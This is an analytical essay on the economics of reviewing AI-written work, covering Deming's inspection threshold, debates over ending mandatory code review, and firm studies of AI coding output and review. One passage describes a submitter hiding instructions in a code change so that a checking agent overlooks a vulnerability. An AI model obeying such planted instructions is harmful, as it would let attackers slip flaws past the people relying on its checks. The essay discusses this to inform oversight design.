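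Past performance is useful only if the process stays the same. Baudin (2017) describes a manufacturing practice, following Deming's logic, in which a factory accepts established parts from trusted suppliers without inspection but checks every unit of a new part, or of any part from a supplier it doesn't trust, until the quality improves. He cautions that only outstanding suppliers with mature processes get to skip inspection, and that in high-technology industries a product may be obsolete by the time its process is mature. AI models fit this description well because developers replace them every few months. Even if a new version has fewer faults on average, it is effectively a new supplier, because its faults may be of a kind that reviewers haven't learned to expect.

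Different kinds of work from the same model can also have very different fault rates. Suppose 80% of a team's items are routine, with a fault rate of 0.25%, and 20% are difficult, with a rate of 4%. The overall rate is 1%, so with 50-hour errors the team would review nothing and lose an average of 0.5 hours per item. If it reviewed only the difficult items, the total time spent on review and lost to errors would average 0.3 hours per item. The rule still works if the team applies it to each kind of work separately, which requires telling them apart beforehand.

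Deming called a supply "chaos" when its quality swings unpredictably across the threshold. For such a supply, he considered either inspecting everything or following a simple sampling plan, which still required full inspection when an escaped fault cost at least 1,000 times as much as a check.

The rule also assumes that faults occur independently, but AI systems often repeat a mistake. If a system misunderstands how a company rounds sales tax, every invoice program it writes may contain the same error. Reviewing one program is then worth much more than an hour, because it lets the team correct all the others, while reviewing the tenth adds little. If nobody reviews any, the company discovers the misunderstanding only after it has spread throughout its programs. Checking some of the items can therefore be better than checking all or none.

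### Review that misses faults

Deming's formula gives review full credit for finding every fault. If reviewers find only a share *d* of them, review is worthwhile when

*p* > *k*₁ / (*d* × *k*₂).

If each missed error wastes 50 hours, an hour of review per item is worthwhile only when more than 2% of items are faulty, assuming reviewers find every fault. That threshold rises to 4% if they find half of the faults, and to 6% if they find a third. At 6%, an hour of review per item is no longer worthwhile even for the older model, which has a 5% fault rate. Ineffective reviewing is therefore a reason to review less, unless the reviewing can be improved.

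Many programmers doubt their own effectiveness as reviewers. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of about 200 developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code from AI agents, and 55% had difficulty with large changes. 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with the amount of code, and only 2% said that reviewing such code was generally not challenging. These opinions about difficulty don't give a value for *d*, but they make it hard to assume that *d* is close to one.

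### The case against mandatory review of code

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that software teams should stop requiring a person to review every change that a coding agent writes. Agents can produce hundreds of lines of consistent, plausible code with subtle errors that a human reviewer is unlikely to see. In his view, the reviewer approves because the code looks right and the tests pass, so the review creates only an appearance of safety. Meanwhile, the queue of changes awaiting review grows as agents generate code faster.

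Monperrus adds that human review was never as good at finding faults as people assumed. He cites research at Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. Developers at large organisations nevertheless spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and often wait more than a day for a response to their own changes. Monperrus would have an independent agent check every change automatically, and people would step in only when the agents are uncertain or the change is risky enough.

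An automated check that costs almost nothing is worth running on every item, even when the chance of a fault is very low. Each fault it removes also leaves less for a human reviewer to find, which makes an hour of human review less valuable. It is still unclear how many faults remain after automated checks and whether people would find them.

Monperrus doesn't present a new experiment on either point. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents try to fix real problems reported in open-source programs. The best agents now succeed more than 80% of the time. A fix counts as successful if it passes the project's tests, but reviewers are most useful for finding faults that the tests don't cover. In a longer draft of the paper, Monperrus acknowledges that the field needs a benchmark comparing agents with human reviewers on the same known faults. Without one, he writes, claims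 that either is better rest on indirect evidence. His claim that human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth is therefore a plausible conjecture.

Vaughan (2026), in a blog post also called *The End of Code Review?*, contrasts the paper with c-CRAB, a benchmark from the National University of Singapore on which the tested agents together handled only about 40% of real review tasks. This result doesn't settle the argument, because the value of human review also depends on how many of the remaining faults a human would find. If we treat the 40% as a rough estimate of the share of faults that agents catch, they would reduce a 5% fault rate to 3%. At that rate, a human reviewer who finds every remaining fault would be worth employing, since the threshold is 2%, but one who finds half would not, since the threshold is then 4%. Monperrus's argument depends on human reviewers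 being poor at finding what the agents miss, which neither he nor his critics have measured.

He also concedes that the agent that checks the code may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote it. He recommends using several different models and accepting a change only if they agree, but lists how often they fail together as a question for research. The answer can determine whether people still need to review the work. Suppose 5% of items are faulty and each of two checking agents misses a fifth of the faults. If their misses are independent, 0.2% of the items remain faulty. If they miss the same faults, the second agent adds nothing and 1% remain faulty. When an escaped error takes up 150 hours on average, the threshold for skipping review is 0.67%, so people could skip it in the first case but not in the second.

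Deliberate attacks are even harder to include in the calculation. Someone who submits a change can hide instructions in it for the checking agent to overlook a vulnerability, and Monperrus admits that nobody has a complete defence against this. Because an attacker chooses the kind of fault to introduce, a low fault rate in ordinary work is weak evidence that checking will catch an attack.

Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code where a named person must answer for the decision. His proposal is therefore less extreme than its title and not far from what some developers already do. Half of the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* required additional human review for high-risk changes. The longer draft also leaves to people any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This exception is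 sensible but hard to apply, because an agent that has never seen a requirement has no particular reason to flag a change that violates it.

In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley agrees that agents can take over reading changes line by line for defects, but denies that this makes review unnecessary. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) similarly argues that reading the code isn't obsolete, but needs to be combined with other controls when nobody can read all of it.

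Others think the answer depends on the project. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a solo developer with no users faces a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. Errors that the solo developer misses do almost no harm, so the threshold for review is high and skipping it is usually right. Osmani also warns that skipping review only defers work. This is true of faulty changes, but if 99 changes out of 100 are correct, skipping review saves the time someone would have spent on those 99.

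### What people learn from review

Review can be worthwhile even when it finds no errors. In *Party of One for Code Review*, Kent Beck gives four traditional arguments for it: sharing knowledge across the team, catching bugs, maintaining shared ownership of the code and keeping standards consistent. Deming designed his rule for inspecting parts, so it accounts only for catching bugs. If an hour of review also gives the team knowledge that saves half an hour of later work, the review takes a net half hour. The threshold for 50-hour errors then falls from 2% to 1%, and the improved model's work is right at that threshold.

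Monperrus replies that agents can explain a change whenever someone needs to understand it, and more reliably than a busy colleague. He admits that teams might lose the informal conversations in which they share unwritten knowledge, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. If those work, what people learn from review is a weak reason to keep reviewing everything. But people learn nothing from explanations they don't read, and a firm that drops review to save time may be reluctant to spend that time on mentoring.

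*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* collects discussions in which practitioners disagree sharply about whether using coding agents erodes the understanding that review once built. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues that gives some reason for concern. People with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well, and most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without an agent. The experiment was about writing code rather than reviewing it, but if programmers learn less from writing because an agent does it, review becomes one of their few remaining chances to learn how the program works.

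This also affects the other quantities in the formula. An escaped error takes longer to repair if nobody understands the program, so *k*₂ rises. Reviewers who no longer know the code well will find fewer faults, so *d* falls. A team that calculates its threshold once and then stops reviewing may be relying on figures that hold only while it keeps reviewing.

### When someone else pays

A correctly calculated threshold can still be wrong for society if the firm that saves time on review doesn't pay the full cost of the errors that escape. This is especially likely with rare, very expensive errors. Suppose the firm in the earlier example would go bankrupt after losing 2,000 hours' worth of money. If an error costs 20,000 hours, the firm's customers and others bear the remaining 18,000. The average escaped error then costs the firm only about 60 hours, so its threshold is 1.67%. At a 1% fault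 rate, the firm gains 0.4 hours per item by skipping the review, but everyone together, including the firm, loses 0.5 hours per item.

A mistake can also cost the firm more than it costs society. When a customer leaves for a competitor after a mistake, the competitor gains most of what the firm loses. A firm might therefore review more than is socially necessary where reputation matters and customers can see who made the mistake. When errors appear years later or nobody can trace them, the firm is more likely to review too little.

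Catalini and colleagues build a general economic model around this problem. They compare two costs for each task: the cost of having an AI agent do it and the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing power and accumulated data make automation cheaper. The cost of verification is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until the true outcome becomes visible and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Experience helps people judge an outcome before it arrives, but experienced people are also more expensive. If an expert verifies work twice as fast as a novice for three times the wage, verification costs half as much again.

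In this model, an agent's work is safe to deploy if automation costs less than human labour and verification costs less than a budget, the most anyone would pay to verify that task. If automation is cheap but verification exceeds the budget, the task is in what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone". They expect this zone to grow because computing power increases much faster than human time and experience. Firms will deploy unverified agents there because they keep the gains while others bear most of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect automation of entry-level work to reduce the future supply of experts, since people become good at verifying work by doing it themselves for years.

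The model usefully explains why competition might lead to too little checking, but it is stricter about unverified work than Deming's rule. It counts agents' work as productive only if a person can affordably verify it, and treats the rest as a source of waste and risk, whatever its fault rate. By that standard, the television manufacturer should have worried about its untested circuits, although 9,998 out of 10,000 were fine. The model's pessimism is more convincing for tasks whose results take years to appear, because nobody can know the fault rate in time to act on it, and Deming himself ruled out skipping inspection when the fault rate is unknown.

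Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the risks they create, together with insurance that can cover the largest losses. In the bankruptcy example, an insurer covering the missing 18,000 hours would have to charge the equivalent of about 0.9 hours per unreviewed item, because the error that causes this loss occurs once in 20,000 items. The firm gains only 0.4 hours per item by skipping the review, so if it had to buy this insurance, it would find it cheaper to review everything. But the insurer would need a good estimate of how often such errors occur, and neither it nor the firm can get one from a single firm's records.

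## What happened to code review in firms that adopted AI?

As AI raised programmers' output, firms had to review less of it, spend longer on review, or both. The two most detailed studies, both from 2026, found different mixes. At a company that set out to double its output, people reviewed and commented on a smaller share of the changes. Across several hundred other firms, the average review took longer and contained more comments, and much of the extra code didn't become finished work.

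### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The firm paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The firm gave them its records but took no part in the analysis.

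The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 28 while those coworkers went from 20 to 22, the method would attribute roughly six of the eight extra requests to AI. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, controls for anything that affected everyone in the same month, including the target, but not for a change in a developer's working habits that happened to begin in the month they took up AI.

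Output per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. The main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold at the firm's April 2026 level of use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew over the following months.

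Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The firm was also growing, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller requests. Lines changed per developer rose about 2.4-fold. Since the numbers of reviewers and active developers grew at about the same rate, lines per reviewer must have risen about as much.

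| Share of pull requests | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved silently by a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing in total, which these percentages do not show. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number that received a reviewer's comment rose by about two thirds, the number silently approved roughly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals doubled. This is what one would expect if each reviewer had a fixed capacity for careful review and approved the rest without comment.

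But comments are an imperfect measure of review depth, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say. Bots also wrote about half of all comments at the firm, according to He and colleagues, so they may have made points that people would otherwise have raised. The fall from 39% to 21% could therefore overstate the decline in how carefully people read. But silent approvals could also hide less careful reading, since nobody knows whether reviewers became more hurried as the number of these approvals doubled.

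Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less thoroughly than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the firm had labelled as AI-written with unlabelled ones of similar size by the same developer in the same month. After the target was announced, people were about as likely to review the labelled requests as the others. They wrote about 9% more comments on the labelled requests, which took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Review declined for all code as volume grew, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label.

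### How waiting times recovered

The firm's waiting times got worse during 2025 and then improved, but careful review had not returned to its earlier speed by 2026. He et al. measured the time within which nine out of ten merged pull requests went from first commit to merge. This time peaked at about 66 hours and fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114 and was still about 73 in 2026.

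The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through the slow review process. Before the target, the share of merged pull requests with human review comments peaked at 48% in one month. It then fell to about 21%. Late in the study, the firm began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

Suppose half of a firm's changes receive careful review and take 60 hours each, while the other half take 10 hours. The average is 35 hours. If careful review slows to 70 hours but only a fifth of changes receive it, and the rest still take 10 hours, the average drops to 22 hours even though no kind of review has become faster. A manager who watched only the average would think the firm had solved its review problem.

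The bolder prediction drawn from the ETTO principle was that reviewers would cut back on checking before their queues grew much. At this firm, the queue instead grew for months, and it shrank only as more changes bypassed human review. Reviewers, or the people who set their rules, seem to have put up with delay for a while before reducing coverage.

The outcome also fits Monperrus's argument that it is unstable to have agents write code while people must review all of it, because review capacity becomes the next bottleneck. This firm moved away from that arrangement within a year. Whether it should have done so depends on what happened to quality.

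### What flat revert rates can't show

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly collapsed. They mainly looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and individual developers' share didn't rise after they adopted AI. If weaker review had let many more bad changes through, developers should have had to undo more of them.

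A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. The online shop that ignored discount vouchers might not learn of its mistake until customers complained weeks later. By then, other code would depend on the faulty change, so a programmer would probably submit a correction instead of reverting it, and the mistake would not appear among the reverts.

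At the level of AI use the firm had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. AI could have been creating more bugs, or developers could finally have had time to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they didn't have the firm's records of reported problems. They also classified changes mostly by their titles, and AI tools write clearer titles than people do, which makes fixes easier to count. But even among changes with clear titles, those with the AI label were more likely to be fixes.

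They also tested whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written work. After an AI-labelled change, the same person was about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the firm's code within a week. But the person was also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, so people who used AI seem to have been busier in general. The test is crude because nearly half of the changes examined were followed by a bug fix within a week, and most of those fixes were presumably unrelated. It also does not count repairs made by colleagues or made more than two weeks later.

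Review was thinnest at the end of the study, so the faults it missed then had the least time to come to light. Reverts as a share of all changes can also look stable just because the number of changes is growing. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold. He and colleagues conclude that their evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out security holes, service failures or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

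### Firms where review became slower

In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) found that review became a bottleneck at a much larger group of firms. Their data come from Jellyfish, a platform that software firms use to analyse their own engineering work. They distinguish AI assistants, which help complete code that a person is writing, from agents, which write and submit code by themselves after receiving an instruction. Firms adopted these tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could make the same kind of comparison as He and colleagues, comparing firms rather than individual developers. Jellyfish read the manuscript only to check that it didn't reveal confidential information.

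The paper has several versions with different numbers. The version from August 2026 covers 718 firms, and the press reported its results in October. A version dated 14 November covers 655 firms and adds data up to August 2026. Woodruff's (2026) blog post, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes the newer results.

| After a firm adopted AI agents | Earlier version, data to March 2026 | November version, data to August 2026 |
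|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work | No significant change | Resolved issues +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Time in review | Submission to merge +49% | Submission to approval +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Effort moved to review | Share of employees reviewing +14% | Review labour +43.4% |

"Finished work" here means tasks that a firm has marked as complete in a planning system such as Jira. Each task, often called an issue, may need several pull requests. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the earlier version found no change in the size or complexity of these tasks, so firms weren't packing more work into each one.

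In the earlier version, the average time from submission to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes also almost doubled. This suggests that AI-written code was of lower quality when submitted, or that reviewers had become stricter. In Chen and Stratton's economic model, AI can affect both the amount of code and its quality, and either effect can create a bottleneck in review.

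People still did most of the reviewing. By March 2026, about 80% of the firms used some form of AI review, but AI wrote only about 23% of the review comments. AI took part in 10.8% of pull requests, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). At the firm that He and colleagues studied, however, automated review reached 84% of pull requests.

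The November results look worse for review times and better for finished work, but they don't necessarily show a trend, because the set of firms changed and so did at least one of the measures (approval comes before the merge). The borderline rise in finished work may reflect growing experience with agents or the different sample.

Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it with little reading. After seeing the November version, he withdrew that claim and concluded that the typical firm was reading code more closely. There is good evidence that firms devoted more effort to review, but an average number of comments shows little about how they spread that effort across pull requests.

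### How slow review holds back finished work

A longer wait for review doesn't by itself reduce the amount of software a firm produces. If review takes ten days instead of seven, each change is finished three days later, but the firm still completes the same number a month and has more changes open at once. By Little's law, the number of changes waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by their average wait. If arrivals rise by 35.7% and waiting time by 56.1%, about 2.1 times as many pull requests are awaiting approval at any moment.

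The loss comes from the work that review creates. When a reviewer returns a change, its author has to stop writing new code to correct it, and the reviewer has to read it again. Reviewers are usually programmers themselves, so reviewing leaves them less time to write their own code. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% as review labour rose by 43.4%. Inc. Russia reported similar findings from a survey of 705 developers by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company: 67% were spending more time checking AI output, and 52% were spending more time correcting it.

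These figures suggest that firms maintained their review depth by adding labour. Review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so labour per request rose by about 6%, while labour per line of code barely changed. The time between a reviewer's first look and approval nevertheless rose by 58.5%. If the labour estimate is a fair guide to hours worked, most of the added delay came from changes waiting between rounds of review rather than from slower reading. The 6% figure is rough because it combines two separate estimates, each with its own margin of error.

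Hiring more reviewers would help less than one might expect. Woodruff points out that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A new employee can't do that job until they have learned the code.

Some of the gain in output disappears before review begins. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared several generations of AI tools used by developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. It found that commits, the individual changes that programmers save, rose by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by about 30%. IT Brew gives a more detailed breakdown for agents that work alongside a developer in real time, with lines of code up 741%, pull requests up 65% and releases up 20%.

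With these interactive agents, most of the gap lies between writing code and submitting it. Developers wrote 8.4 times as many lines of code as before but submitted only 1.65 times as many pull requests, so either each pull request contained about five times as much code or they threw much of the code away. The gap between pull requests and releases is far smaller. Demirer and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to a human "weak link" in production. Review may be that link, but people also have to decide what to build, combine the pieces and judge when a product is ready. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, because a program can be longer without doing more.

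Chen and Stratton's figures could have other causes too. If pull requests rise by 35.7% and finished tasks by 13.7%, the number of pull requests per finished task rises by about 19%. Some of the extra pull requests may repair earlier AI-written changes. Others may be small improvements that nobody had time for before and nobody records as tasks, in which case some of the missing output exists but isn't counted.

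Data from companies that sell engineering analytics show a similar gap. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from one of them, Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their review times were 91% longer and they had 9% more bugs. These figures are weaker evidence than either of the two main studies, because Faros has a commercial interest in the problem it describes and teams that choose to use a lot of AI may differ from others in other ways.

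### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' estimates of AI's effect on output are closer than their headline numbers. The 3.1-fold rise at the firm He and colleagues studied includes the effects of hiring and everything else that changed over the period, whereas Chen and Stratton estimate that adopting agents itself increased pull requests by 35.7%. He and colleagues' most comparable figure is an average increase of 42% per developer, or 22% after allowing for changes that affected the whole firm in a given month.

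But reviewers have to deal with the actual volume of pull requests, which probably differed a great deal between the firms. A firm that receives a third more pull requests can move some of its programmers into review, as Chen and Stratton's firms did. A firm that receives three times as many would need to triple its review labour to keep the same coverage and depth, but He and colleagues' firm had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The size of the increase relative to review capacity may explain much of the difference.

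The two studies also measured review depth differently. He and colleagues counted how many pull requests received any comment from a human reviewer, while the published accounts of Chen and Stratton's results give the average number of comments. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose four out of ten pull requests used to receive five comments each, and now two out of ten receive 14 each. The average has risen 40%, from 2 to 2.8, while the share with any comment has halved.

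Something like this seems to have happened at the firm with the target. In one of He and colleagues' estimates, the average number of human comments per pull request rose by roughly 40% after the announcement, even as the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. So the 35–39% rise in comments across Chen and Stratton's firms doesn't show that reviewers read every change more closely. They could have spent more effort on difficult changes while approving more of the others without comment.

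The target may have made silent approval more attractive, because a merged pull request counted the same whether the reviewer had studied it for an hour or for ten seconds. He and colleagues can't test this, because the whole firm received the target on the same day. They report how review coverage changed but don't estimate the cause. Output barely changed when the target was announced, which suggests that employees didn't simply produce more because they were told to. The target could still have influenced which shortcuts managers accepted later, when the queue had grown.

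Automatic approval explains only part of the decline. It can account for changes that no person reviewed, whose share rose from 11% to 32%, but it can't directly explain why people commented less often on the changes they did review. The share of human-reviewed pull requests that received a comment fell from about 44% before the increase to about 31% by the end. If the firm had sent its simplest changes to automatic approval, people would have been left with the harder ones, which should have drawn more comments.

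The firms Chen and Stratton studied may also be unusually careful. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. Chen and Stratton's sample could also include many firms like the one He and colleagues studied, even if the average doesn't reflect them.

Other data suggest that firms vary widely. LinearB, which sells tools for managing software development, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. According to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, the best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' requests within 30 days, and the weakest merged only 37%. Agents' requests also waited more than five times as long for review as other requests. At He and colleagues' firm, the wait for a first human review was only about 15% longer for AI-labelled work. One likely reason is that each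 AI-labelled request in that comparison had a developer as its author, who could remind a colleague to review it, whereas LinearB found that work submitted by an independent agent often has no clear owner.

He and colleagues' data end in April 2026, four months before those in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper. The later study shows longer delays, whereas delays should be shorter if firms everywhere were already giving up on careful review. Many firms may have been at an earlier stage of the same process. GitHub said in its annual report that agents started more than 40% of pull requests, up from 17% in March 2026, according to Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*. Firms that felt the pressure only in mid-2026 could be at the stage He and colleagues' firm was at in 2025, with a growing queue and most of its human review still in place. If so, the share of their pull requests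 with a commented review should fall over the following year as their waiting times get shorter.

A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that firms can review most of their AI-written code without reading it closely. Among 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 82% said that people still reviewed most or all AI-written code. Yet 58% said they understood only the code's general intention, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its automated tests. More firms tracked their use of AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, than tracked defects found after release (30% against 22%). Inc. Russia, which reported these figures, adds that 45% of respondents called review the main obstacle to releasing software on time. The answers are self-reported, but few respondents would have a reason to exaggerate how little they understand.

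### Did less review lead to more faults?

Neither study found a clear increase in faults, although one firm had cut back on human review and the others had expanded it. At He and colleagues' firm, reverts stayed flat. In Chen and Stratton's November version, the estimated change in bug reports per developer was slightly negative but not significant.

This challenges the view that careful human review is essential. If human review were catching many serious faults, a firm that let the share of changes with a commented review fall by almost half should have suffered. Automated review may have caught those faults instead, although its reliability is a separate question. Or the lost human reviews may have been finding very little, as Monperrus would expect.

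Woodruff reads Chen and Stratton's result the opposite way. Developers submitted more code and its quality was lower, but users didn't report more bugs, so he thinks reviewers must have been catching the extra faults. If bug reports per developer stayed the same while pull requests rose by 35.7%, bug reports per pull request fell by about a quarter, which fits his account. But they would also have fallen if the added changes were mostly minor, or if their faults hadn't yet been discovered.

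Reverts and bug reports provide too little evidence for either argument. Chen and Stratton have no records of service failures, which are often the most expensive consequence of bad code. In one of their 21 interviews, an engineer described failures caused by AI-written changes, after which the company required a senior employee to approve all such code. One account can't show how common this is, but it shows how a firm might discover that its review was too weak even if its average number of bug reports hadn't changed.

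A better test would link each failure to the review the faulty change received. Researchers could then compare changes of similar size and risk that received a review with comments, an approval without comments or only an automated check. Planting known faults would be more direct, since it wouldn't depend on anyone noticing the damage later.

### The reward for faster review

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, the output of finished software rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the first scenario. Over five years, these increases are equivalent to average annual growth of about 10% and 35%, respectively.

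These numbers are a poor forecast because they extend a model over five years of rapid change in the tools, and the model's starting point includes an effect on finished work that is only borderline significant. They are more useful for showing why managers might be tempted to speed up review. A manager who believes even a fraction of the difference has a strong reason to ask why review takes so long.

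A firm could reasonably check less code as delays at its review bottleneck led to greater losses of output, even if the quality of the code did not change. Under Deming's rule, a one-hour review that could prevent a 50-hour error was worthwhile above a fault rate of 2%. At a bottleneck, each hour of review also holds up work that other people have already done. If that delay loses the firm another two hours' worth of output, the review effectively takes three hours and the threshold rises to 6%.

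Woodruff contrasts two ways a firm can speed up review. The first is to make changes smaller, improve tests and provide tools that help people understand code. The second is to loosen the rules for automatic approval and set targets for merging quickly. Both look the same on a chart of approval times, but only the first keeps someone who understands the change, and the difference may take months to become visible.

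Reviewers don't always welcome faster review methods. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American companies that use its AI systems. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes one company that tried to double its expert reviewers' output through automated approval. The reviewers resisted, and the company's leaders considered offering them gift cards to cooperate.

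## Why do individual reviewers check less?

Reviewers check AI output less closely when checking is hard work, when they rarely find anything, and when a missed fault does them little harm. Much of this is a reasonable way to save effort, but some of it happens because people overestimate how safe the output is or trust it over evidence in front of them. The best-known experiments on these causes are several years old and had people search images or use AI systems that gave one-word answers, so applying their findings to AI-written reports and code takes some inference.

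### Effort and reward

By 2022, researchers had repeatedly found that people accept wrong answers from AI systems, even when the systems give their reasons. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that this happened because checking the reasons in the earlier experiments took about as much effort as doing the task.

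They asked crowdworkers to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. They measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. In some conditions participants saw only the suggested exit, and in others they also saw the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake.

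When participants saw only the AI's suggested answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest ones, where solving the maze without help took the most work. A written route ("left, up, right") was tedious to follow and helped no more than having no route. In another version, the highlighting changed colour where the route crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero, but people evidently don't accept an AI system's answer when they can see the mistake in it.

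Higher pay also reduced overreliance in a study of 114 people, who each earned a bonus of one cent per correct maze in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. Showing the route had a larger estimated effect than raising the bonus, although the two estimates come from separate statistical models.

Participants offered the low bonus had little reason to check. The AI had been wrong in one maze out of five during training, so catching every mistake would have earned a participant an extra 0.2 cents per maze at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. At the study's usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, it takes 30 seconds to earn 10 cents but only 0.6 seconds to earn 0.2 cents, which is too little time for anyone to check a large maze.

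A reviewer faces Deming's choice, but she weighs her own losses instead of the firm's. Suppose a check takes her ten minutes and always finds a fault if there is one. If the firm loses 50 hours to a missed fault, checking saves it time on average whenever the fault rate is above 0.33%. If the same fault only leads to an awkward half-hour conversation for her, she gains from checking only when the rate is above 33%. Between those two rates, she checks only if she is conscientious or someone makes her.

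### Reliable systems

A reviewer who knows that a system is usually right has less to gain from checking it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes this with a small economic model, in which a person can either follow the machine or make an effort that guarantees the right answer. She makes the effort only when the chance that the machine is wrong outweighs the effort required.

Suppose a reviewer gains 1 from a right answer and loses 0.2 from the effort of checking, which always gives her the right answer. If the machine is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75 on average and checking is worth 0.8, so she checks. If a better machine is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she stops checking. The better machine lowers the pair's accuracy from 100% to 85%, even though she makes the better choice for herself both times.

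Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on the candidate's mathematical ability. He knew the candidates' real scores from an international test of adult skills. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or practically perfect, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the analysis covers the other 32.

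| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 s | 30 s | 19 s | 19 s |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent much less time than those with the 75% system, but their time didn't differ significantly from that of recruiters with no AI. The group with the weaker system stood out, spending about ten seconds longer on each application. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. The results are therefore better explained by people staying alert when they doubt a system than by people getting lazy when the system is good.

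The effect on accuracy is also weaker than the title suggests. The gap of about one percentage point between the two imperfect systems could easily be due to chance. The difference was borderline significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. He also notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. One group read that its system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read "well" and "some". The recruiters may have reacted to this wording. If so, the way a manager introduces a new AI system could influence how closely people check it.

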